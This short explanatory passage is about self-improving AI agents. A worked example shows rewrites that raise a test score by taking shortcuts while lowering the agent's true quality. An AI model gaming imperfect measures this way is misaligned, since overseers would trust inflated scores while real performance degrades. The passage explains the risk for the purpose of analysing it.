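Errors can also accumulate because the tests measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system's true performance can fall as it improves on an imperfect measure, even if it never changes its goals. Suppose every accepted rewrite raises an agent's test score by 1 point. Half of the rewrites also raise its true quality by 1, while the other half are shortcuts that lower it by 2. After a hundred rewrites, the score has risen by 100 points and the true quality has fallen by 50. Proving only that each rewrite would raise the score would not have prevented this.
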